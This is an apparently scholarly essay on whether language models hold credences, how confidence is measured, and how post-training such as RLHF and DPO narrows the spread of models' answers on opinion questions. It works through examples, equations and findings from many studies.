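Keeling and Street treat a credence as a real state of a system that, together with the system's goals, helps explain what it does. The best argument that models have credences is that credences would explain some of the models' abilities. For instance, a model can move through a simulated space using text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. Researchers have also trained separate classifiers that use only a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones better than chance.

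Keeling and Street find this evidence inconclusive. The model may describe the space by using statistical patterns in language. The internal activity may carry information about truth without working as a belief, since a system's desires would also carry that information if the system happened to want true things more strongly. And a state that distinguishes truth from falsehood does not have to come in degrees.

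The evidence from internal activity is also harder to extend to opinions, because training the classifier requires statements labelled true or false, and moral claims have no neutral labels.

### What would stated confidence measure?

The most direct way to attribute a credence to a model is to ask it for a number. Keeling and Street object that a model samples its reply at random, so any single number is one of several it could have given. Averaging many replies would reduce this problem, but the average might still depend on how the researcher asks.

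*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three measures of confidence in five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. The models expressed confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and by choosing whether to answer or pass. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering was worthwhile only if confidence was above two thirds. The three measures barely agreed, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. The models stated a confidence of at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but chose to pass on 27% of those questions.

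Stated confidence can also be incoherent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports how much confidence models gave to each of four answers, only one of which could be right. The four figures should add up to 100%, but their average total ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence and whether they presented the answer as the model's own.

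This last test also works for opinions, since checking coherence doesn't require an answer key. But a model may pass just because it is good at arithmetic, without having degrees of belief.

### What would repeated answers measure?

Another technique infers confidence from how consistently a model answers. If the model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers attribute a credence of about 95% to it. Keeling and Street point out that the result depends on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, which divides the model's raw scores, as in temperature scaling. A higher temperature makes the sampled answers more random.

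Suppose the base model in the meat example answers "no" 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. It would answer "no" 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 55% of the time at 2. Another common setting keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the model would always answer "no". Neither setting changes what the model has learned about meat.

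Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no tokens removed. These settings preserve the probabilities the model learned, but they still see no established reason why the variety of its answers should match its degrees of belief.

There is some evidence that consistency is informative on factual questions. Across 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did, and had a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Wagner and Abend's perfect guesser would not show this pattern, because it would repeat its best guess however unsure it was. Real models evidently aren't perfect guessers, so how often they give an answer can still carry information about whether it is correct.

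An opinion question may have no correct answer, so the chance of giving an answer may carry no information about correctness. Answers can also vary for reasons other than degree of belief. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people often gave different answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse concluded that many of them had no stable opinion and were answering anyway. If someone says "yes" half the time because he has no stable opinion, it would be a mistake to attribute to him a credence of 0.5.

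Stable answers don't prove high confidence either. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), rewording all 18 items of a questionnaire hardly changed the average scores of eight models, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two versions. So the models probably weren't answering at random or relying on the exact wording. But the woman who is 65% sure about meat would also give the same answer every time.

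### What would output probabilities measure?

Reading the next-token probabilities avoids repeated sampling, but the model assigns these probabilities to tokens, while credences are about propositions. Keeling and Street try several rules for deriving credences from token probabilities, and find a difficulty with each.

The simplest rule treats the model's probability of answering "Yes" as its degree of belief that eating meat is wrong. This leaves out "sure" and "absolutely", which mean the same thing, so it helps to add the probabilities of all such words. Researchers who study survey answers also rescale the totals for "yes" and "no" so that they sum to 100%, which removes irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". But rescaling also discards "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express real attitudes. If a model gives "yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, it is unclear how to combine them into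 a single degree of belief. Rewording the question changes the probabilities too.

Discarding the intermediate answers could be especially misleading on questions of value. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values from a list that includes truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. A researcher who offered only the two values would have recorded a preference every time.

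Even a perfect rule for combining token probabilities into answer probabilities would not establish whose attitude they express. A base model's probabilities partly reflect uncertainty about who wrote the text, which suggests that they forecast somebody else's answer. For a post-trained model, they may show only which reply the model tends to give.

### Stated probabilities that predict decisions

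There is now better evidence that a capable model's stated probabilities reflect something that also guides its behaviour. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. They applied two tests. First, the decision should provide no information about whether the patient has the condition beyond what the stated probability provides. Second, as the stated probability rises, decisions should shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient has the condition.

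Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of illness but orders further tests mainly for the group that turns out to be sicker. Its decisions then reflect information that the 30% leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies across four medical settings, but they were small for the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, went further by treating belief as a hidden number that each output reveals imperfectly. They used 500 cases from each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they collected 16 outputs from a model, consisting of three judgments of probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16. For each decision, they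 fitted a simple equation:

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

The values of a and b could vary between decisions, but b had to be positive, so a higher z always made the action more likely. If a model's outputs were unrelated, a value of z inferred from some of them would not predict the rest.

In the most capable models, probability judgments and decisions predicted each other well. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from one and used it to predict the other, the predictions typically ranked between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance would give 50%. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive success of an estimate based on all the other outputs.

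Some of the decisions also described the same choice in different ways. For example, a model could be told to act whenever the probability of an event is above one third, or be offered a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, which is worth accepting at the same probabilities. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was described as a bet. The strongest models showed little of this difference.

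These results weaken Keeling and Street's doubts about stated confidence. A number that predicts many separate decisions is more than an isolated piece of text, and the failures that Ghosh and colleagues found may be partly due to the small size of their models. But Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. They show that attributing beliefs to a model helps predict its behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that a belief inside the model causes that behaviour.

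In another experiment, they had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. This complicates the use of repeated answers to measure belief, because a model that answers "no" in 60% of conversations might be fairly sure of "no" in some and fairly sure of "yes" in others, without being 60% sure of "no" in any of them.

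### From diagnoses to values

Smolin and Wilder's questions all have correct answers, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player is the werewolf. The evidence on values is less direct and more mixed.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied choices with no single correct answer. In one set, models chose between two drugs, each of which was better than the other in at least one of efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. The researchers fitted a simple equation to each model's past choices, and it predicted 80% of new ones. But the feature that the model named as most important matched the one that the equation identified only 61% of the time. The equation only estimates what drove the choices, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in that estimate. Still, the results suggest that the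 models have stable priorities but report them imperfectly.

Mahajan and colleagues compared the values that models ranked highly with the values they favoured in concrete dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could decline to rank two values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could decline in both tasks, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, partly because so few definite choices remained. A weak match between rankings and choices may therefore result from the method. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak correspondence between stated and enacted values in people as well as in models.

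None of these studies tested whether a stated credence in a moral claim predicted a range of decisions. Such a test would face a problem that the medical ones don't, because different credences can lead to the same decisions if the model also differs in how bad it takes the wrong to be. Suppose a model plans menus and avoids meat whenever the expected moral badness exceeds the benefit. If its credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.2 and it counts the wrong as ten units of badness, the expected badness is two units. With a credence of 0.8 and a badness of 2.5 units, the expected badness is also two, so it plans the same menus.

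In the kidney example, researchers can separate confidence from stakes by specifying how bad a missed diagnosis would be. This is harder with eating meat, because how bad it is, if it is wrong at all, is part of the moral question. Researchers could get around this by stipulating a fixed penalty for acting wrongly, much as in Ridge's example of punishment after death. If one number then predicted both the model's stated confidence and its choices under many different penalties, they would have good reason to call that number a credence about meat, although nobody could score it neutrally.

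## How does post-training narrow the spread?

In the meat example, post-training raises the probability of "no" from 60% to 97%. This can happen without the model learning anything about meat. Reward training multiplies the odds of one reply over another and can turn a slight preference among raters into near certainty.

### Rewarding the best reply

A base model learns to give each continuation roughly the probability with which it occurs. Reward training instead teaches the model to raise the average score of its replies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this as treating the model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. A good policy only has to choose the best action, so it doesn't need to reproduce variety as a good model of text does.

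Suppose "no" gets a reward of 0.3 and "yes" gets nothing. A base model that answers "no" 60% of the time has an average reward of 0.18. Answering "no" more often raises the average, so the best policy is to answer "no" every time, for an average of 0.3. The best policy would be the same if "no" had an advantage of only 0.001. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it doesn't depend on a faulty reward or poor training. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring reply, or vary among replies that tied for the top score.

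Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one and averages it over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed. The model now has to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

The positive number β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. This objective has an exact solution:

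new probability = base probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.1, the advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds of "no" by exp(0.3 ÷ 0.1), which is about 20. The base model's odds of "no" are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, so the new odds are about 30 to 1. The model now answers "no" about 97% of the time and "yes" about 3%.

| Probability of "no" | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
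|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (base model) | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.180 |
| 80% | 0.240 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| 97% | 0.291 | 0.039 | 0.252 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.051 | 0.249 |

Going from 97% to certainty would add 0.009 to the reward but 0.012 to the penalty, so it isn't worthwhile. With a stronger penalty, the model would stop much earlier. For the same reward advantage, the probability of "no" would be 80% if β is 0.3 and 67% if β is 1.

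The result depends on the base model's split, the reward advantage and β, not on the 70% of people who answer "no". A developer could reach 70% by setting β to about 0.68, but would have to know the survey result in advance to choose that value.

### What the penalty preserves

Korbak and colleagues interpret the penalised objective as Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities using evidence. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, exp(reward ÷ β) serves as the evidence, and the trained model approximates the updated probabilities. In the meat example, the evidence favours "no" by 20 to 1. They think penalised training works because it aims at this target distribution. Reward training without the penalty degenerates, and methods that aim at a target distribution without reinforcement learning do well.

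The comparison with Bayesian updating could lead someone to mistake the 97% for a better-informed opinion. In an ordinary Bayesian update, a move from 60% to 97% would reflect evidence about whether eating meat is acceptable. Here the "evidence" is that a good reply scores highly, so the model has learned what raters reward.

Korbak and colleagues also say that the penalty maintains the base model's diversity, but it guarantees only that "yes" keeps some probability, and the worked example shows how little that may be. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found much the same trade-off in planning tasks. Without the penalty, the model's outputs kept getting less varied. With it, the model retained some diversity but was less accurate on its training problems.

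### How a small majority becomes a large one

Developers usually estimate rewards by asking raters which of two replies they prefer and assuming that the chance of preferring the first is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−reward gap)). Under this assumption, an advantage of 0.3 means that only 57% of raters prefer the reply that says "no". In the example, training turns this 57/43 split among raters into a 97/3 split in the model's answers. If the raters were divided 70/30, like the people in the survey, the gap would be 0.85, and with the same β the model would say "no" more than 99.9% of the time.

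*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) warns that developers can cause this effect by pooling ratings from people who disagree. Such disagreement is common; Korbak and colleagues cite two early RLHF projects in which pairs of raters agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons.

The spread can also narrow when raters have no view about the question. Skobelev and colleagues describe research which found that raters tend to favour replies that are more probable under a base model, even when the replies are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds 0.1 times the logarithm of the base probability to each reply's reward, and β is again 0.1. The formula then squares the base probabilities and rescales them, so a 60/40 split in favour of "no" becomes 69/31 only because "no" was already more probable.

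Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward and, like pretraining, trains the model to predict text. It therefore narrows the spread of opinions if the example replies are more uniform than the text the base model learned from. That seems likely when the writers follow one set of guidelines, or when another chatbot wrote the examples.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, suggest that narrowing may also be useful to an assistant. To write a long, coherent reply, a model has to predict roughly what it will write later, which is easier if it tends to make the same points in the same order. They sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts from older models such as Llama 2. The RLHF models' replies shared long passages word for word, even when the overall variety of phrases was similar to the base model's. When continuing their own text, the RLHF models gave their most likely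 next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7. On text written by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models. This explanation fits long replies better than one-letter survey answers, which need no planning.

### The first large survey comparison

The best-known evidence in 2023 came from that year's paper *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues. They built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, and asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the questions. They compared the models' next-token probabilities for the options with the answers of the US public and 60 demographic groups. Their measure took account of the order of the options, so "a fair amount" counted as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" did.

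Models trained on human feedback generally matched public opinion less closely than base models did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.774 for liberals. The scores for text-davinci-003 were lower, at 0.661 and 0.721, and the drop was larger for very conservative Americans.

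These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models differed in size and training data as well as in post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate any one cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later weakened it further by finding that such similarity can come from nearly uniform answers. But the result for Biden is hard to explain that way. The model put over 99% on one side of a question that divided the country, so it had plainly lost the spread, whatever produced the spread in the base model.

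### Better on consensus, worse on disagreement

SimBench, by Hu and colleagues, tests how well 45 models predict the distribution of people's answers across 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality tests and economic choices. For 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Hu and colleagues calculated how much tuning changed the prediction score and compared this change with how divided people were.

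The benefit of instruction tuning fell steadily as people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.94. Where people largely agreed, tuning improved scores by up to 40 points. On a scale of disagreement from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (people divide equally among the options), the benefit disappeared at around 0.8, and above that the tuned models did worse than the base models.

Hu and colleagues then estimated two opposing effects of tuning. It made the predicted distributions more concentrated, which lowered scores by an average of 1.74 points. Holding concentration constant, tuning raised scores by 6.46 points, which they attribute to better understanding of instructions and of the people described in the prompt. The net gain was 4.72 points. By these estimates, post-training reduces accuracy by narrowing the predictions, but its benefits are larger on average.

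For this comparison, Hu and colleagues read the base models' distributions from next-token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. They had a good reason, because the tuned models did much worse when judged by their next-token probabilities, often far worse than a uniform guess. But *SimBench* therefore compares what base models are likely to answer with what tuned models report about people. Every tuned model differs from its base model in both training and measurement method, so no statistical adjustment can separate their effects. Some of the 6.46 points may come from asking for percentages, and the true narrowing of next-token probabilities is probably greater than the benchmark shows. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) draws the same contrast in its title.

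The scoring may also overstate how well base models do on divided questions. The benchmark compares a model's error on each question with the average error of a uniform guess across the whole dataset. A model that always predicts equal shares therefore scores zero on average, but it scores well on questions where people are evenly divided and badly where they agree. Base models' answers are often close to uniform, so part of their advantage on divided questions may require no knowledge of public opinion.

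Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by how each kind of training penalises errors. Predicting text heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people do say. Penalised reward training mainly discourages replies that its target distribution makes unlikely, and only lightly penalises leaving out a minor reply. This difference could matter for long replies, where a model can't match the target exactly. But on a yes-or-no question, a model can easily represent a 97/3 split, so the narrowing comes from the target itself.

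Fine-tuning on human behaviour can have a different effect. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments, scored 8.54, compared with 1.21 for the base model, and did relatively well where people disagreed. The ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 16.56, but most of its advantage came where people agreed.

### Less spread across simulated people

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) tested one model at several stages of training with the same six World Values Survey questions, using 10,000 answers from respondents in 12 countries. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, including age, religion and general outlook, and asked for that person's answer as a number. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real ones, so a ratio of 1 means equal spread.

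The main comparison follows Llama 3.1 70B through the training stages that produced Tulu 3, an openly released assistant. The last row adds DPO training on World Values Survey answers to other questions. The distance in the last column is how far a group's simulated answers would have to move along the answer scale to match the real distribution, so lower is better.

| Stage | Exact answers predicted | Ratio of spread | Distance from people's answers |
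|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| DPO version plus survey training | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The base model's answers were more spread out than people's. Supervised fine-tuning removed about half the spread but barely changed accuracy, and the later stages changed little. Survey training raised accuracy by 8.2 percentage points over the DPO version. It also made the distribution even narrower while bringing it closer to people's answers, so narrowing the spread doesn't always worsen the match.

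Unlike the narrowing in the meat example, Ziaei's ratio reflects only differences between the simulated people, because the model gave only its most probable answer to each prompt. A model that gives "no" a 60% probability and one that gives it 97% would both answer "no" every time. The fall from 1.22 to 0.59 therefore means that the model's answers varied less from one simulated person to another, but not necessarily that it gave each answer a higher probability.

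In a separate test of the survey-trained model, Ziaei sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, and only 3.7% of them changed. The model must therefore have given its top answer a probability of about 96% on average. This is the same kind of narrowing as in the meat example, but the test covered only survey-trained models, so we can't tell from it how much of the narrowing came from ordinary post-training.

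A ratio of 1 is also the wrong target for a model that makes a single best guess about each person, because two people who fit the same description often answer differently and one guess can't represent both. Ziaei estimates that a perfect predictor of the average answer for each description would have a ratio of about 0.31, so the survey-trained model's 0.50 looks less alarming. For Nigeria, however, the model's ratio was 0.11, well below the 0.31 that Ziaei estimates for that country, because the model didn't use informative differences between the descriptions of Nigerians.

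The loss of spread was uneven across countries from the first stage of post-training. The base model's ratio was almost the same for the five rich Western countries (1.21) as for the other seven (1.22). After supervised fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the rest. But models from the Qwen 3.5 9B family showed little or no such gap, so post-training doesn't always produce one.

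One question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10. The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 simulated people, while the real Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44. Developers may want an assistant to answer 1 when asked for its own view, but that answer is a clear error when a researcher has asked what a particular Kenyan would say.

Ziaei also trained Qwen 3.5 9B with a reward that was higher when an answer was more common among people in the same country. Like the matching reward that Ma and colleagues tested, this reward favours a model that always gives the most common answer. The ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21, while accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%.

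### Which stage does the narrowing?

Ziaei's results point to supervised fine-tuning, and Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, reached a similar conclusion from longer replies. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models and saved copies during training. Each copy answered 550 questions five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral.

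The example replies largely determined which way a model's stance shifted, even when the base model and training method stayed the same. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the neutral share of its replies on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, raised the neutral share by one point and the supportive share by 15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's replies were neutral because they came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides.

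Later training on preferences usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in a standard dataset took nearly the same positions. Under the reward formula, replies with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so training on such pairs should change the model's positions little. When they built a dataset in which the two replies took different positions, preference training changed the model's positions too. Even with the standard dataset, though, one training method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

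OLMo 2's developers released a version from each stage, and Hu and colleagues' *SimBench* scores for these versions show how much the pattern can vary with model size. A negative score is worse than a uniform guess.

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| DPO | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
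| Final version | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

The score fell at supervised fine-tuning for all three sizes, but the benchmark also switches at that stage from next-token probabilities to stated percentages, which it uses from then on. DPO then made the smallest model worse and the other two much better, so later stages don't always continue the trend from the first.

Research on other kinds of question is equally mixed. *The One-Word Census* (2026) studied one-word answers in 96 categories and found that, in several openly released models, most of the narrowing happened during supervised fine-tuning. The most popular answer among chatbots already tended to rank first in the base models. In one model, fine-tuning left that ranking unchanged but raised that answer's share of the leading candidates' total probability from 44% to 58%. However, part of the change during fine-tuning was the model learning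 to answer at all.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that direct preference optimization (DPO) narrowed the spread more than supervised fine-tuning did in versions of Mistral 7B. Average next-token entropy, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two lines of models trained in the same three stages and found that one lost most of its variety at supervised fine-tuning and the other at DPO. In some tasks, the final reinforcement learning stage increased variety.

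Skobelev and colleagues add that some post-trained models give more varied answers than people do, which their collision ratios can show. This is consistent with the formula. If the base model answers "no" more often and the reward is higher for "yes", a small amount of training evens out the answers before further training narrows them. With β at 0.1 and an advantage of 0.04 for "yes", the 60/40 split becomes almost exactly 50/50.

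### Can the model still give the other answer?

A model that nearly always says "no" may still be able to argue for "yes" when asked. Dierking and colleagues tested whether narrowing affects this ability as well as the model's default answer. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had excluded from training.

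Early in supervised training, the models began choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the other side. Under both RLHF and DPO, this decline was greater when the penalty for diverging from the base model was weaker. The models kept the ability to answer from the other side longer when they wrote answers in their own words, but it declined there too.

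The models failed more often because they could no longer identify which option expressed the requested view than because they refused outright to follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues then gave the final Llama 3.1 models a little training in matching options to views. Their success at both identifying and following the other view rose from near zero to over 90%, while their default answers mostly stayed the same. The instructions for the two tasks were very similar, so part of the gain may have come from learning the format. Still, such a quick recovery suggests that the narrowed models had kept some knowledge of the other view.

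The experiment trained models strongly in one direction, whereas developers of real assistants train for many aims at once. It shows the effect one-sided training can have on the spread of answers, but it doesn't measure how much spread current assistants have lost.

Dierking and colleagues also propose keeping the default answers varied by adding a second penalty for departing from a target distribution of views, which someone has to choose. The best solution keeps the same replies within each view and changes only how often each view appears. In the meat example, a developer might choose the survey's 70/30 split as the target. If the target and the reward-trained model's 97/3 split had equal influence, the new odds would be the geometric mean of the two, and the model would say "no" about 89% of the time. In two preliminary experiments, a practical version of the method moved a model closer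 to its target on one cultural difference while rewards pushed it toward one side of another cultural difference.

### More alike, but with more views in each reply

The discussion so far treats each reply as expressing one view. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied replies written without a length limit. They put 434 short questions on controversial subjects to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and sampled five replies to each. GPT-4 classified every reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

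Most of the base model's replies were "yes" or "no", and replies to the same question often disagreed. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its five replies were more consistent. Their average overlap in vocabulary rose from 0.17 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means that two replies use the same words. Average reply length also rose, from 37 words to 412, which may account for some of the overlap. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from variety across replies to variety within each one. They also found that the content missing from the chat model's replies was mostly unhelpful, so they saw little evidence that post-training had suppressed useful information.

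On the meat question, then, a post-trained model might write nearly the same reply every time and still tell each reader why some people think eating meat is wrong. That would answer Wagner and Abend's objection that each user receives only one opinion. If a researcher allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to pick a side, and the 97% doesn't show the more balanced reply it would otherwise have given.

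The study used one small, now old model, and some of its questions were about facts rather than values. Its labels are also coarse. A reply that mentions the minority's view in half a sentence could receive the same "both" label as one that gives the two sides equal space, so the rise in "both" replies doesn't show how fairly they treated each view.

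## Is it a category error to call the narrowing lost calibration?

A category error, or category mistake, describes one kind of thing in terms that make sense only for another. Magidor (2025), in *Category Mistakes*, gives the example "The number two is blue". Numbers don't have colours at all, so this is odd in a different way from a plain falsehood such as "2 + 2 = 5". Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who made the idea famous in 1949, defined it as "the presentation of the facts of one category in the idioms of another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes*).

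If it is a category error to say that post-training makes a model lose its calibration on opinion questions, the error is not an obvious one. It would resemble Ryle's best-known example, in which a visitor tours the colleges, libraries and offices of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The question sounds sensible until someone explains what kind of thing a university is. Similarly, whether the claim about calibration makes sense depends on what kind of thing a model's answer probabilities are.

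### The argument for a category error

The argument began with factual questions. When OpenAI reported in March 2023 that post-training had reduced GPT-4's calibration, some readers on the forum LessWrong were alarmed, and one commenter on *GPT-4*, a post about the release, thought it a bad sign for alignment in general. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, was less surprised. If a model gives A an 80% chance of being right and B 20%, he wrote in the same discussion, he would probably want it to say "A" every time, or better still "probably A", as a helpful person would, rather than say "B" one time in five.

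If a model always gives the answer it thinks more likely when it has to answer yes or no, a graph of its answer probabilities will make it look badly calibrated. Christiano argued that for most agents "the probability you say yes" differs from the probability they assign to "yes" being right.

Laird, who blogs about forecasting, had been puzzled by the same graph and credits Christiano's comments with helping to clear up the confusion. Laird imagines asking a chatbot how likely it is that a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The chatbot might reply "90%" while giving that reply a probability of 80%. The 90% is a forecast we can check against what happens on Mars, whereas the 80% is how likely the chatbot was to give that reply.

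Wagner and Abend's distinction between estimating a distribution and predicting a response makes much the same point. Applied to opinion items, it leads to this argument:

1. Only forecasts and credences can be well or badly calibrated.
2. A post-trained model's answer probabilities are frequencies of choice, which are neither forecasts nor credences.
3. An opinion item has no correct answer against which anyone could check a forecast or a credence.
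4. So the narrowing of a model's answers to opinion items can't be a loss of calibration.

The second and third premises are independent objections, so anyone who calls the narrowing lost calibration has to answer both. If the second is true, the 97% in the meat example can't be miscalibrated because it isn't a credence, and the same would hold for a factual question, such as what the capital of France is. If the third is true, nobody could score the 97% even if it were a credence.

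### Can any percentage be calibrated?

The first premise is that a gap between a percentage and how often an outcome occurs is a fault only if the percentage was supposed to predict that outcome, which is reasonable. The premise can't be about whether the gap can be calculated, since the formula for calibration accepts any percentage. Suppose a chess player opens with her king's pawn in 90% of her games and wins 55% of those. The difference is 35 points, but nobody would call her overconfident by that amount, because the 90% records how often she chooses an opening and implies nothing about how often she wins.

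It needs one amendment, because a number can become a forecast when someone else uses it as one. A spectator who bets on the player's next opening at odds based on the 90% is treating her habit as a forecast, which can be checked against her later games. If the player changes her style, the spectator's forecasts will become inaccurate, although she has made no mistake.

### Are a post-trained model's answers only choices?

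There are good reasons to accept the second premise, at least roughly. Reward training favours whichever reply scores best. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that is 30% sure therefore does better by guessing than by admitting doubt. Under that scoring, how often a model gives an answer need not reflect how sure it is.

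The most direct evidence comes from Jang, Kim and Lee's July 2026 study, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction evidently affected its answers. When told to choose 1 half the time and 5 half the time, it correctly avoided 2, 3 and 4, but it also never chose 5.

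GPT-4o correctly described the 70/30 distribution when asked to do so in a single reply. Across five such targets, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.52 for separate answers and 0.03 for descriptions. Rewording the prompt and asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly improved the separate answers, and none of the seven variations brought their distance below 0.43. One variation had the model work through a sampling procedure, but that requires a random number, which the model couldn't produce. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

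Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. For some targets, the most probable answer was over a million times as probable as the next. A user would need a temperature of about 17 to turn that into a 70/30 split, but the highest setting available is 2.

GPT-4o's 100% for A can't be its estimate of A's share, because it puts that share at 70% when asked. We would expect this from the second premise. But the prompt contained the target, so the model could have copied the 70% from there.

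A test on 100 Pew opinion items was harder, because the prompts didn't contain the survey results. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each item as 100 invented respondents, and separately asked it once to estimate how the whole population would split. The distance from the real results was 0.46 for the simulated answers and 0.22 for the estimated splits. They also put the same question to the same invented person 50 times, and in 57% of cases the answer never changed. Using the demographic details of real respondents didn't help.

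A lack of information about public opinion doesn't explain the failure. On the 25 items where GPT-4o's reported splits were least accurate, they were still closer to the survey than its simulated answers were (a distance of 0.34 against 0.49). Varying the option order and question wording from call to call cut the distance for simulated answers from 0.46 to 0.36. In two smaller models, it also moved the combined answers towards the split each model reported when asked. This suggests the models contained more information about the population than their answers to a fixed prompt showed.

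Jang and colleagues call the failure one of "calibration, not randomness". They argue that the software running a model supplies the randomness, so the model only has to supply the right probabilities. This is fair for their experiments, because the prompt specified either a distribution or a kind of person, and the answers didn't match what it specified. But failing to imitate a distribution doesn't imply that the model was too sure of anything, and someone who asks whether it is wrong to eat meat hasn't asked the model to imitate one.

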